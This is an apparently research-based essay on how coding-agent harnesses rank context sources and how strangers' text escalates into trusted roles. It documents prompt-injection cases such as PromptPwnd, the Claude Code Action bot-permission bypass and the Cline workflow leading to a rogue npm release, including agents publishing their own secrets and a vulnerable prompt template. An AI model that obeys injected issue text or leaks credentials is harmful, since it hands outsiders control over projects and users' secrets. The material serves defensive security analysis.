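The choice matters even if nobody attacks the agent. Suppose a project's file says to run the full test suite after every change, and the user asks the agent to skip the tests. In Codex both instructions are at the user level, so under OpenAI's rules the later one prevails and the agent skips the tests. In Cline the file ranks above the user, so a model that obeys the hierarchy would run the tests anyway. The project's maintainers can't know which will happen when they write the file.

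Li and colleagues give placements for three kinds of source in seven of the agents:

| Agent | Project instruction file | Skill descriptions | Information about the environment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | User | User | System |
| Codex | User | System | User |
| Gemini CLI | System or user | System | User |
| Qwen Code | System | System or user | User |
| Kimi CLI | System | Mostly system | User |
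| Cline | System | System | User |
| OpenCode | System | System | System |

The order in Claude Code is the hardest to defend. It loads CLAUDE.md, a file people write to instruct the agent, at user level, and loads commit messages, which programmers write for each other, above it. Cline does the reverse. Li and colleagues report no reasons for any of these choices, so there is no basis for calling them workarounds.

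### GEMINI.md in two versions of Gemini CLI

He et al. also recorded the level at which six agents load project instruction files. They agree with Li et al. on five of the six. Claude Code and Codex load the files at user level, and Qwen Code, Kimi and OpenCode load them at system level. The two teams tested different versions of each agent, so these placements seem to have been fairly stable.

The results for Gemini CLI differ. In a nightly build of version 0.39.0, Li and colleagues found that the agent normally put a project's GEMINI.md file at system level, but put it at user level when it used just-in-time loading. In their test of version 0.50.0, He and colleagues listed GEMINI.md at user level.

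With just-in-time loading, Gemini CLI delays part of its search for instructions until a tool opens a file or folder. The harness then looks for GEMINI.md files in that folder and the ones above it, up to a trusted root, according to *Provide context with GEMINI.md files*. The model therefore gets a component's instructions only when it works on that component.

Google changed the relevant code between the two versions. The May pull request *chore* (SandyTao520, 2026) made just-in-time loading the default path and removed the setting that turned it off. The commit, also called *chore*, deleted the setting's documentation, according to which turning it off would "load all GEMINI.md files into the system instruction up-front". The pull request is listed in *What's Changed*, the list of changes for version 0.44.0. Google released version 0.39.0 on 23 April 2026, version 0.44.0 on 27 May and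 version 0.50.0 on 8 July, according to Gemini CLI's release notes.

This probably explains only part of the difference between the studies. The deleted documentation already described just-in-time loading as the default, and Li and colleagues don't explain why they describe the system level as normal. The pull request's stated purpose was to clean up code for features that had already launched. SandyTao520 doesn't mention trust levels, so the change may have removed a route to the system prompt for reasons unrelated to security.

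### Skills

A skill is a file of instructions for one kind of task, such as making a presentation, that the agent can open when it needs them. Badhe, Shah and colleagues explain in *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) that putting every skill's full instructions in the context would slow the model down and make it less accurate. The harness therefore first supplies only a short description of each skill, and the model reads the full instructions if it decides to use the skill.

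As a result, a skill's description is in the context of every session, even if the agent never uses the skill in that session. Most of the twelve agents put the description at system level. Li and colleagues say that Claude Code and Qwen Code use the user role instead, but their list of file locations gives the system role for Qwen Code.

A skill's full instructions can have less authority than the one or two sentences that describe it. Gemini CLI returns the instructions at the tool level, and He and colleagues list an invoked skill's text at the user level and its description at the system level.

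The model needs skill descriptions to choose a skill, but they don't have to be at system level, as Claude Code demonstrates. GitHub's reason for keeping users' text out of tool descriptions also applies to skill descriptions from strangers. Many skills come from strangers through community sites such as ClawHub, and Li and colleagues note that such sites often don't vet them strictly.

Li and colleagues list Kimi CLI's skill descriptions as user text when they come from the agent's own skill folder in the user's home directory, and as system text when they come from the project's skill folders. The user probably chose the skills in the home directory, but those in a project may have arrived with someone else's code. If the listing is right, Kimi CLI gives the less trustworthy descriptions the higher privilege.

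### File names and commit messages

An agent works faster with information about its environment, so harnesses give the model the date, the operating system and the current folder. Some also add a list of the project's files or its recent history in Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Li and colleagues found that vendors typically don't document these sources.

Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Cline load file names at user level. Google does document this in Gemini CLI's settings reference, which lists an option to include the directory tree in the first request. The option is on by default, and users can turn it off.

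When Claude Code starts in a Git project, it runs several commands and adds their output to the system-level context. This output includes the messages of the five latest commits, the names of files with uncommitted changes, and the user's Git name. Kimi CLI gives similar Git information to a subagent that explores the project, but at user level.

A project's contributors choose its file names and write its commit messages, and in an open-source project they may be strangers to the person running the agent. Anthropic advises developers not to put tool output directly into a system message, yet version 2.1.88 of Claude Code put the output of Git commands at system level. The harness ran these commands, not the model, so the output was not formally a tool result, but it came from the same people as it would have if the model had run them.

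A harness could give the commit history less authority by letting the model fetch it through a tool, as Tiptap's toolkit does with documents. Fixing a spelling mistake may not require the history.

Most of the harnesses also put plain-text tags around text from each source, which have the same weakness as Antigravity's.

### How many of the placements are faults

The 64.9% figure is a share of the places from which a harness can load changeable text, not of the text that the model reads. A source may be a long instruction file or a single branch name. An agent that looks for skills in eight folders has more sources than one that looks in two, even if the user has only one skill. Some sources load only if the user turns on a feature or adds a plugin, so an ordinary session uses fewer than the total.

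A marker also shows only where the text arrived, not how much its role changes what the model does.

The system level can be the right place for text from a configuration source, depending, as with retrieved documents, on who can write to the source. If a programmer who is both user and operator writes a preference in a file in their home folder, loading it at system level gives them no authority they don't already have. Many of the 97 configuration sources are of this kind.

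However, configuration files can belong to a project as well as a user. Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Aider and OpenCode all read settings from the project's folder, so a person who downloads a project may download someone else's settings with it. Some agents can also edit their own settings, so the agent, rather than the user, may have written the file in the user's home folder.

Li and colleagues don't report how many of the 183 system-level sources an outsider could write to. Their scope figures do set a minimum for those that belong to a project. Of all 282 sources, 74 apply to everything the user does, 181 to one project and 27 to one session. For each agent:

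project sources at system level ≥ system sources − (user-wide sources + session sources)

Gemini CLI has 17 sources at system level. It has 7 user-wide sources and no session sources, so even if all 7 are at system level, at least 10 of the 17 must belong to a project. Adding up the minimum for each agent gives 85 of the 183, or 46%.

Whether each of the 85 places is a fault depends on the project. A system-level AGENTS.md is harmless in a private project with one programmer. In a company's project, it gives colleagues authority over the user, which the company may want. In a project the user has just downloaded, it gives that authority to strangers. OpenClaw accounts for 25 of the 85, and its workspace includes files about the agent itself, such as IDENTITY.md, which a stranger would have no ordinary reason to write.

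The file has the same name and location in all three cases, so a harness that assigns roles by file name will give them the same role. The lowest suitable level is the safer default, and the harness could raise it once the user says they trust the project.

Li and colleagues also found in tests that, in all twelve agents, text from a low-trust source could move into a source that the harness loads at a higher trust level. A file that only the user is supposed to write may therefore contain other people's text, so the harness also needs to control what the agent can write there.

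### The vendors' responses and the proposed manifest

Li and colleagues reported their findings to the vendors or maintainers of all twelve agents. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged the findings, and new versions of Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline include mitigations. Measures under discussion with vendors include loading fewer sources, filtering out malicious instructions and disclosing more about how the harness assembles the context.

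The researchers don't identify which changes in the new versions respond to their reports. Gemini CLI's release notes up to version 0.54.0, from August 2026, list several security changes but don't attribute any to the study. So it is unclear whether any vendor has changed a source's role or only made the source harder to misuse.

For the longer term, Li and colleagues propose that each vendor publish a context manifest that lists every context source, its role and scope, and when the harness loads it. They compare it to a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components so that users can check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them.

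Google already publishes part of this for Gemini CLI. Its page on GEMINI.md files lists their locations and the order in which the harness loads them, and the command `/memory show` displays their combined text. The page does not mention the message role, so a user can read the instructions the model received but can't tell whether they rank above the user's own. A manifest could have shown the change to GEMINI.md between versions 0.39.0 and 0.50.0 as a changed entry. Without one, finding the change required comparing two studies and a deleted paragraph of documentation.

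The manifest that Li and colleagues propose would be more useful if it also stated who can normally write to each source. Role and scope alone can't distinguish a project's commit messages from a settings file that only the user edits.

Publishing a manifest would not correct any placement, and the manifest could be wrong or out of date. A vendor could test the entries automatically before every release by planting a marker in each listed source. Finding sources the vendor left out is harder because it requires searching the code, and CORA's search missed two of the 30 known sources in Codex and four of the 42 in Gemini CLI.

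## Subagents, scheduled tasks and summaries that lose the source of a text

A harness assigns roles to files at launch. It also builds new contexts later, and each time it carries over some existing text and assigns that text a role again.

Limited space is one reason to rebuild. Everything in a session has to fit within the model's context window, so Codex may summarise a long history and discard the less relevant details, according to OpenAI's *Prompting*. Subagents also save space, because each one works in its own context and returns only a summary. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* recommends using one when a side task would flood the main conversation with search results or logs.

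Harnesses also rebuild context so that the agent can keep working without the user. In Claude Code, a user can set a goal, and a small model checks after each turn whether the agent has met it. If not, Claude starts another turn, as Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains. A scheduled task stores a prompt and sends it to the agent at a set time.

### How a sentence loses its source

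Suppose a programmer asks an agent to write help pages for a new feature. The agent opens a notes file in the project and finds the line "Use British spelling in the help pages." The line arrives as a tool result, and the programmer may never have read it. It can return in several ways:

| What the harness does | What the next context might contain |
| --- | --- |
| Starts a subagent | "Write the page about exporting files. Use British spelling." |
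| Resumes a goal | "Finish all the help pages in British spelling." |
| Runs a scheduled task | "Correct any American spelling in the help pages." |
| Shortens the history | "The user wants British spelling." |

If these texts arrive as user messages, the model can't identify the preference as coming from a file. The result would puzzle a programmer who wanted American spelling, even without an attack.

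Escalation, as He and colleagues define it, depends on a text's fixed origin level, P(c), and its assigned level, Pτ(c), which the harness chooses when it builds the context at step τ. The text *c* escalates when:

Pτ(c) > P(c)

The line about spelling starts at the tool level and reaches the subagent at the user level, so it has escalated.

The definition is harder to apply when the model rewrites the text. The main agent wrote the subagent's task partly from the programmer's request and partly from the file, and He and colleagues assign no level to a model's own output. Treating the whole task as tool output would take authority away from the programmer's request, while treating it as a user message would give the line from the file authority it didn't have. Labelling the task correctly would require a separate label for each part.

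### The roles that harnesses give to rebuilt text

He and colleagues tested six coding agents and found that the user level was the usual choice:

| Harness | Task for a subagent | Resumed goal | Scheduled task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | User | User | User |
| Codex | User | User | User |
| Gemini CLI | User | User, through a plugin | None listed |
| Kimi | User | User | User |
| OpenCode | User | User, through a plugin | User, through a plugin |
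| Qwen Code | User | Reminder only | User |

This choice is practical because a subagent needs an instruction it will act on. Vendors rarely document their reasons, but Nous Research's *Recurring Loops (/loop)* gives one for Hermes Agent. It describes each scheduled wakeup as "a normal user-role turn" and adds that leaving the system prompt alone keeps prompt caching intact. That is a good reason not to use the system prompt, but it doesn't explain why the wakeup should look the same as something the user has just typed.

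60ke's *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析* quotes the code Codex uses to put a goal in a user message inside special tags. The accompanying text calls the goal "user-provided data" and tells the model to pursue it as a task, "not as higher-priority instructions". The model can also create a goal itself by calling a tool. The tool's description tells the model to do so only when the user explicitly asks, but the model may not always comply, so the label "user-provided" is an assumption about the goal's source.

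Some rebuilt text can end up in a system prompt. A Claude Code user can ask Claude to write the definition file for a new subagent, and the body of that file becomes the subagent's system prompt. If Claude copied the line about spelling into the file, the line would take priority over the task. In its instructions, Anthropic tells the user to open the file and check it.

He et al. found that models mostly refused requests that arrived as tool output but carried them out when the harness presented them as user tasks. In their Codex example, the agents also had different information, because the main agent had inspected the relevant file before it refused and the subagent started without the results of that inspection. With those results, the subagent might have refused too, even with the request in a user message.

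Claude Code's subagents also start without the parent's conversation. According to Anthropic, the parent passes on only a prompt, unless the subagent is a fork, which inherits the whole conversation. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, set out a rule for what a subagent *b* may inherit from the memory of its parent *a*:

- Full inheritance: m(b) ⊆ m(a)
- Partial inheritance: m(b) ⊆ σ(a, b), where σ(a, b) is the part that the parent selects
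- No inheritance: m(b) = ∅

This rule limits how much memory a subagent receives, but it doesn't control which role the text is given. A subagent with no inherited memory can still receive the line about spelling in its prompt. A fork would presumably keep the line as a tool result, along with anything the parent had learned about the file. But the fork would take up more space, and it would inherit any misleading or outdated text the parent had read, which is Cai and colleagues' main concern.

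### Summaries of long histories

A summary combines the user's requests, the model's decisions and facts from files. Whether it can attribute each to the right source depends partly on how the harness formats the history.

Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, compared nine open-source coding agents. Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Continue give the summarising model a list of messages with their roles. OpenCode, Cline, Aider, OpenHands and pi flatten the history into one string, with a plain-text label before each message. These five don't escape identical labels that appear inside a file, so the summarising model can't distinguish them from labels the harness added.

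Dabirsiaghi ran 15 trials for each harness, using three models. With the five harnesses that flatten the history, the summary recorded text from a tool result as the user's instruction in 87% to 100% of trials. This never happened with the other four. Most of these tests used the harnesses' real summary prompts and a copy of how they pass on the history, not the complete products.

Accidental confusion is much less common. In a separate test of pi's prompt, the summary attributed the text to the user in 87% of trials when the text contained an imitation label, but in only 6% when it didn't. So an ordinary line in a notes file would usually keep its source, at least in the summary's wording.

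When a summary attributes a sentence to the user, the agent treats it much like a real instruction from the user. Dabirsiaghi gave agents a summary that told them to leave one folder alone, followed by a task that required changing a file there. Their plans avoided the file in 98% of trials when the instruction had really come from the user, and in 92% when it had come from a tool result. Without the instruction, they avoided it in 6%. These figures measure plans, not completed edits.

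Over five rounds of summarising, pi never corrected a wrong attribution made in the first summary. Getting the first summary right matters most, because by the second round the original tool result is no longer available for comparison.

The role of the finished summary matters as well. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, joins the summary S to the user's first message u₀ and discards the turns in between:

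new context = system messages, then (u₀ + S)

Anything the summary retains from a file now shares a message with the user's original request. Only the wording can separate them.

OpenAI took more care to preserve the user's words when it added summaries to Codex. According to OpenAI's *feat*, the new context contained the summary and all the user's earlier messages. Codex also introduces the summary as the work of another language model. In a later change, OpenAI replaced old developer messages in the shortened history with current ones from their original source, because outdated permission instructions could otherwise carry over.

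OpenClaw relies on instructions to the summarising model to keep track of sources. Its prompt, which *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) reproduces, tells the model to preserve who said what when a conversation has several participants, and to leave unattributed statements unattributed. This helps distinguish users, but the quoted rule doesn't cover tool output. The prompt also puts the previous summary under a user label, although that summary may contain facts from files and web pages.

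### Qwen Code's goal reminder

According to He and colleagues, Qwen Code's harness only reminds the agent that a goal exists, and the agent calls a tool to retrieve the goal's text. The text therefore enters the new context at the tool level. If part of the goal came from a file, this design doesn't give that part a user's authority.

The agent has to make an extra tool call to retrieve the goal, or work from what it remembers. A tool result can also have too little authority for the goal. He and colleagues list Qwen Code's goals as something only the user can create, so a goal's text usually starts with a user's authority. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, a tool result has no authority of its own, so a reminder in a user message would have to tell the model to follow the goal it retrieves.

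He and colleagues didn't test how well the goal design works. They tested Qwen Code's stored prompts using scheduled tasks, which the agent can create and which return as user messages. The restriction on who can create a goal may protect users more than the tool call does, because it stops the agent from turning a file's contents into a goal.

A harness could treat the whole history the same way. *You don't need long context* (2026) proposes keeping a record of every message and giving the agent a tool to read selected parts. Its argument is about accuracy. An agent that has to remember a long series of coin tosses will eventually lose some of them when its history is summarized, but it can look them up in a complete record. A record that includes each message's role would also preserve the source. But the user's own earlier instructions would then come back as tool results, so the harness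 would still have to tell the model which parts came from the user.

### Provenance labels and their costs

Agent software may need to record a message's source separately from its role, as OpenClaw shows. One OpenClaw session can send a message to another, and earlier versions stored it as an ordinary user message. GitLab's *OpenClaw inter-session prompts could be treated as direct user instructions* (2026) dates the advisory on this problem to 18 February. According to the full text published by the security company Miggo, neither the receiving agent nor software that read the transcript could distinguish these messages from the user's.

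OpenClaw version 2026.2.13 added a provenance field that identifies messages from other sessions. These messages kept the role `user` for "provider compatibility", according to the advisory. The new field limits the effect of this workaround. When OpenClaw rebuilds the context, it also adds a marker that the model can see. The marker shown in OpenClaw's current documentation says that the message isn't from the user.

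For the repair, OpenClaw's developers had to update the code that sends messages, the code that reads transcripts and the functions that create memories, because any component that ignored the field would still treat the message as the user's. GitLab's *Lower-trust background runtime output is injected into trusted System* (2026) describes another route, in which output from background work could enter later turns as trusted system events. GitLab's *Authenticated /hooks/wake and mapped wake payloads are promoted into the trusted System* (2026) describes the same fault in messages that wake the agent. Both advisories date from 9 April, less than two months after the first.

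A label may also fail to reach the model. Nous Research marks summaries in Hermes Agent with a metadata key so that its interfaces can distinguish them from real messages. The code removes the key before sending the request, and a comment beside that step mentions strict gateways, which presumably reject fields they don't recognise. The model then has only the summary's wording to indicate its source, even when the user's screen shows the source correctly.

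Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions* explains that Claude Code labels messages from other sessions for the receiving model and limits what they can do. Such a message can't answer a permission prompt, and Claude Code never executes a command written in it. These limits hold even if the model ignores the label. They also prevent a user's approval in one session from carrying over to another.

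When one of Anthropic's scheduled tasks runs in the cloud, Claude carries out the saved prompt, but the prompt can't approve actions during the run because it shows only that an authorised session stored it earlier. Other software can start a task and send extra text, such as an error report, which Claude Code labels as untrusted data. Unless the task's author mentions this text in the saved prompt, Claude will treat it as background and may not investigate the error.

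When a summary has already lost its labels, a harness can try to restore them. Dabirsiaghi tested a program that compares each statement attributed to the user with the real user messages, which the harness still has. If a statement resembles untrusted text more closely than anything the user wrote, the program marks it as unattributed. The setting determines how many errors it catches and how many correct statements it wrongly marks:

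| Setting | Wrong attributions caught | Correct statements marked as unattributed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 82% | 9% |
| 0.15 | 77% | 2% |
| 0.40 | 56% | 0% |

Requiring an exact match caught nearly all the errors but rejected 72% to 100% of the correct statements, because good summaries paraphrase. For harnesses that flatten their history, Dabirsiaghi recommends escaping the labels first, which prevents most of the errors this program would otherwise have to find.

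Copying the user's messages word for word avoids paraphrase. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) requires this for any harness with long chats, and suggests rereading rules from their files after each summary, which adds one more read. Exact copies take up space, though, and one very long paste can use up the whole allowance. A harness that copies only typed messages can also lose a decision the user made by clicking an option, because the click reaches the model as a tool result.

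## GitHub workflows that put strangers' text in a privileged agent's prompt

On GitHub, anyone with an account can open an issue (a bug report or a request) on a public project or send a pull request (a proposed code change). Popular projects receive more of these than their maintainers can read, so many now have an agent sort the issues and review the changes. The agent runs automatically and holds some of the project's credentials. The maintainers' own template often puts a stranger's words directly in the agent's prompt as part of its task, so the words can gain authority without passing through a summary or a subagent.

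The practice is common. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GitHub search in September 2026 returned about 30,300 workflow files that mention Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 that mention OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 that mention Google's Gemini CLI Action.

### How a workflow runs an agent

GitHub Actions is a service that runs programs in response to events in a project. Maintainers write files called workflows, each of which lists the events that start it and the jobs to run. A job is a series of steps on one machine. Each step is either a shell command or a reusable component called an action. The Claude Code Action starts Claude Code.

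Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, describe how these parts fit together. For an agent that labels new issues, the order is roughly this:

1. Someone opens an issue. GitHub starts the workflow and gives it a record of the event, which includes the issue's title and body.
2. GitHub fills in the prompt template, where the maintainers have left slots for the title and body.
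3. The action checks who triggered the run, if it has such a check and the maintainers haven't turned it off.
4. The agent reads the finished prompt and calls its tools.
5. The agent adds the label itself, or a later step reads its answer and adds the label.

The job holds a `GITHUB_TOKEN`, a key to the project. Maintainers can limit it to reading or also let it change issues and code. The job also needs a key for the model provider, and some jobs hold cloud or publishing credentials. If the agent can run shell commands, it may be able to reach any credential on the machine. Isbarov and colleagues found that the standard step for downloading the project's code leaves a copy of the token there.

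GitHub limits this risk by default by withholding a project's secrets from pull requests that come from a fork, a stranger's own copy of the project (OODA Loop, *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*). But an agent needs its provider's key to run, so this default also stops automatic review of strangers' code. To test Gemini on such pull requests, Isbarov and colleagues had to change the workflow's trigger from `pull_request` to `pull_request_target`, which makes the secrets available. Maintainers who want agents to review these pull requests automatically must decide whether to expose their secrets in the same way.

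### What the template does

A typical faulty template looks like this:

```yaml
prompt: |
  Choose a label for this new issue.
  Title: ${{ github.event.issue.title }}
  Description: ${{ github.event.issue.body }}
```

GitHub replaces each expression in braces before the agent starts, so the agent receives:

```text
Choose a label for this new issue.
Title: [WORDS TYPED BY A STRANGER]
Description: [WORDS TYPED BY A STRANGER]
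```

All three lines arrive at the user level, although the maintainers wrote only the first.

Wang and colleagues built a program, TaintAWI, that follows text from an event into a prompt, and from the model's answer into later steps. They ran it on 13,392 workflows that use AI actions. In 881 of them, text that outsiders can write had a path to a privileged agent or command. A check on who could trigger the run blocked that path in 362. The researchers reviewed the other 519 by hand and judged 496 to be exploitable.

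In 429 of the 496 workflows, the text came from the title or body of an issue. In 103, the text went to an agent with tools. In 419, a later step acted on the model's answer, so the text could affect the outcome even if the model had no tools. Some workflows had both faults. OpenAI's Codex project had a workflow of this kind. Its template inserted the issue's title and body into the prompt, a setting let anyone trigger the run, and a second job applied whatever labels the model chose. OpenAI acknowledged the report.

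The harm in these cases varies a great deal. Wang and colleagues count a wrong label as an attacker's success, and they judged exploitability from the workflow files, not from attacks on the live projects. Isbarov and colleagues ran real workflows in temporary projects of their own. Of 69 ways in which injected text might cause harm, 14 worked. GitHub's infrastructure or the agent's sandbox stopped others, including some that a simulation had predicted would succeed. They chose the 69 partly to include blocked routes, so 14 in 69 isn't a general success rate. Still, the results mean that a path from an issue to a prompt is evidence of a design fault but only weak evidence of how much damage would follow.

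### PromptPwnd

Daelman's *PromptPwnd* is an early public account of the fault, written for Aikido, the company that reported the flaw in Vercel's AI SDK. Daelman found the fault in workflows built on Gemini CLI, Claude Code, Codex and GitHub's AI Inference, and reported that at least five Fortune 500 companies were affected.

Google's Gemini CLI project used an agent to sort new issues. Its developers had taken the standard precaution against an older fault, in which a stranger's issue title becomes part of a shell command, by putting the title and body in environment variables, which a shell treats as data. But the template then inserted the contents of those variables into the prompt, where the model had no comparable protection. The agent could edit issues, and its job had access to a Gemini key, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token that could change issues and pull requests.

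Daelman tested a private copy of the workflow with test credentials and showed that text in an issue could make the agent publish secrets. Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report. Wang and colleagues later found the same pattern in an example workflow that Google distributed with its Gemini CLI Action, and Google fixed that one too.

### The Claude Code Action's permission check

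The Claude Code Action has a stronger default. It is meant to run only if the account that triggered it can write to the project, so a stranger's issue shouldn't start the agent at all. RyotaK (2026), in *Poisoning Claude Code*, found a gap in the function that checks this. In simplified form, its logic was:

```text
if the account's name ends in "[bot]": allow
otherwise: allow only if the account has write or admin permission
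```

GitHub gives the `[bot]` suffix to GitHub Apps, which are programs that act on GitHub under their own names. Anyone can create an app, and an app can open an issue on a public project where nobody has installed it. The exemption looks reasonable because maintainers trust the apps they install, but the suffix doesn't show that an app is one of them.

A second function checked that the account belonged to a person, but only in tag mode, where someone summons Claude by mentioning it. Agent mode, where the workflow supplies the prompt, lacked this check. By default, the action could change a project's code, issues, pull requests and workflow files. Anthropic used a similar workflow in the action's own repository, so RyotaK warned that an attacker could have altered the action and reached every project that depends on it.

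Anthropic's stated policy contradicted the code. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Security* (2025) told users that apps and bots "cannot trigger this action". A few days later Anthropic added a setting, `allowed_bots`, that let maintainers admit bots, and by October the revised security page described bots as blocked by default "for security reasons". The exemption was a design fault. It may have been meant to keep bots admitted through `allowed_bots` from failing the write check, but neither the documentation nor the description of the repair explains it.

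The fix extended the check for a human account to agent mode. Anthropic (2026) merged it on 15 January, three days after RyotaK reported the flaw. RyotaK identifies this commit as the security fix, but the developers explained in the pull request that some users had been banned because automatic events started Claude many times in quick succession. A comment in the new code is about preventing loops triggered by bots, so someone reading only the commit would have thought it fixed a nuisance rather than a security flaw.

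The change also broke an integration, stopping the automatic code reviews in a project that tests patches for the Linux kernel. One of the project's developers wrote that "we unknowingly relied on the bug", meaning the missing check, and restored the reviews by listing the permitted bots in `allowed_bots`.

### A risky setting in the official example

RyotaK's second finding is a workaround that lets strangers trigger an agent. Maintainers need this if they want the agent to sort strangers' issues, and the Claude Code Action has a setting for it, `allowed_non_write_users`. Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues set it to `"*"`, which lets anyone trigger the agent. According to a comment beside the setting, the workflow requires it if people without write access create issues.

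Anthropic had already labelled this setting "RISKY" in its documentation, called it a significant security risk, and advised using it only in workflows with extremely limited permissions, such as those that can only label issues. RyotaK thought this advice was too permissive. The permission that allows labelling also allows editing and deleting issues, the job always has an Anthropic key, and the action published a summary of its work that anyone could read. Many projects had copied the example.

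Anthropic's *Security* (2026) records a 13 January commit that would require maintainers to confirm the wildcard with a second setting. The commit lists the danger of setting the wildcard by accident as low. Anthropic later rated the vulnerabilities RyotaK reported at 7.8 out of 10 and paid $4,800 for them. Between February and April, it turned off the public summary by default, restricted the GitHub commands the agent could run in Anthropic's own workflows, and made the action ignore issues and comments edited after the run began. It also began removing credentials from the environment of programs that Claude Code starts. Anthropic says this last measure "reduces but does not eliminate prompt injection risk".

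A separate advisory, GitHub Advisory Database's *Claude Code Action* (2026), describes how the author of a pull request could configure the agent that reviewed it. The action downloaded the proposed version of the project and read the agent's list of tool servers from that version's `.mcp.json` file. Version 1.0.74 of the action restores that file and the `.claude` folder from the project's existing code before Claude Code starts (OSV, *CVE-2026-47751*, 2026).

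Isbarov and colleagues found the same fault with instruction files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, and every provider they tested was vulnerable to at least one serious attack. They describe these files as operator-level instructions. Li and colleagues used markers to show that Claude Code and Codex load them at the user level, so in those two agents the file may gain less authority than Isbarov and colleagues suggest, though still more than a stranger's file should have.

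### The Cline incident

The maintainers of Cline, one of the twelve coding agents in Li and colleagues' study, combined several of these choices in a workflow they added on 21 December 2025. The workflow used the Claude Code Action to answer new issues. According to adnanthekhan's *Clinejection*, the template inserted the issue's title into the prompt, the wildcard let anyone with a GitHub account trigger the run, and the agent could run shell commands and edit files.

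The maintainers had limited the permissions of the job's GitHub token, which should have contained the damage. But a project's workflows share a cache of downloaded components, and Cline's nightly release workflow used components from it while it had access to the credentials for publishing new versions. A job with few permissions could therefore influence a job with many. The nightly credentials could also publish ordinary releases, so keeping them separate from the production credentials gave no protection.

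adnanthekhan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, tried several times to reach the company, and published the details on 9 February. Cline removed the agent workflows the same day, stopped using the cache in its publishing workflows and set about replacing its credentials. It later called its slow response "unacceptable". It had also deleted the wrong token for npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, so the exposed token still worked.

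On 17 February someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), the only change was an added instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate agent that users hadn't asked for. Cline withdrew the version after about eight hours, and its editor extensions were unaffected. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites an estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads from the security company StepSecurity. According to the AI Incident Database, Cline found no evidence that user data had been exposed.

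Nobody has publicly confirmed how the attacker got the token. adnanthekhan found signs of cache tampering in failed nightly runs from 31 January to 3 February, and considers the issue workflow the most obvious way in, but not a certain one. The advisory mentions only a compromised token. The leak and its consequences are established, and the agent probably played a part in them.

Cline's release workflow required a maintainer's approval for production releases, but anyone with the npm token could publish without using the workflow. After the incident, Cline switched to having the workflow prove its identity to npm, so there is no long-lived publishing token to steal.

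### The April 2026 disclosure

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, disclosed the same kind of fault in Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent (SecurityWeek, *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*).

The agents took in strangers' text from different parts of GitHub. Anthropic's reviewer read a pull request's title, and Google's action put an issue's title and body in its prompt. In both tests, the agent published its own provider key on GitHub. Copilot Agent works on issues that someone assigns to it and proposes code to resolve them.

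GitHub had given Copilot more protection outside the model than the other two agents had. According to the disclosure, which ThreatCluster reproduces, GitHub filtered the agent's environment, scanned for secrets and restricted network access. Guan reported getting past all three measures. Each is meant to stop a secret from leaving a job that already holds it, which is harder than running the agent in a job without the secret. Google paid a $1,337 bounty for the report on its action.

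### Whether the tool or the workflow's author is at fault

The vendors have a reasonable case for blaming workflow authors. By default, neither Claude Code Action nor Codex Action runs when a stranger triggers it. Daelman notes that a Codex workflow is vulnerable only if its author has loosened two settings. Cline's maintainers gave their agent a shell and editing tools, far more than the limited permissions Anthropic's documentation recommended.

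Wang and colleagues put more of the responsibility on the tools. They examined 1,033 actions listed as AI-assisted and found that only 21 had any setting to control who could trigger them. Of the 881 workflows with a path from outsiders' text, 335 had an effective check built into the action, and only 56 had one written by the workflow's author.

Comparing their counts of confirmed cases with their counts of workflows supports this view:

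| Action | Built-in check on the caller | Workflows | Confirmed cases | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code Action | Yes | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |
| Codex Action | Yes | 492 | 14 | 2.8% |
| Claude Code Base Action | No | 227 | 20 | 8.8% |
| Gemini CLI Action | No | 244 | 31 | 12.7% |
| AI Inference | No | 795 | 393 | 49.4% |

The two Anthropic rows are the most informative comparison because both actions run Claude Code. The base action is a simpler component without the check, and its share of confirmed cases is about 35 times the other action's. People may use the two for different tasks, and AI Inference only returns text, so its users often feed the answer to a later step. These differences probably explain only part of the gap.

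The official examples also make workflow authors less to blame. A maintainer who copied Anthropic's workflow would have seen a note beside the wildcard that it was required, but would have had to open a different page to learn that it was risky. Google's example had no check to turn off. Authors are responsible for the permissions they add, but a vendor that publishes a template can expect people to use it unchanged.

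### Repairs

A safer version of the labelling workflow divides the work between two jobs. In outline:

```yaml
choose-label:            # runs the agent
  permissions:
    issues: read
  prompt: |
    Read issue ${{ github.event.issue.number }}.
    Answer with one word: bug, feature or question.

apply-label:             # ordinary code, no model
  needs: choose-label
  permissions:
    issues: write
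  run: add the label if it is one of the three, otherwise stop
```

The two data flows compare as follows:

Faulty: [STRANGER'S WORDS] → prompt → agent with a write token → any change the token allows

Repaired: issue number → prompt → agent reads [STRANGER'S WORDS] as a tool result → one of three labels → ordinary code with a write token

Wang and colleagues recommend passing only the number, which keeps the stranger's words out of the user's message but is a weak fix on its own. Daelman found that when anyone could trigger the Claude Code Action, a privileged token was almost always at risk, even if Claude fetched the text with its own tools. Fetched text has a lower trust level, so the model is less likely to follow it, but the agent's permissions determine what happens if it does.

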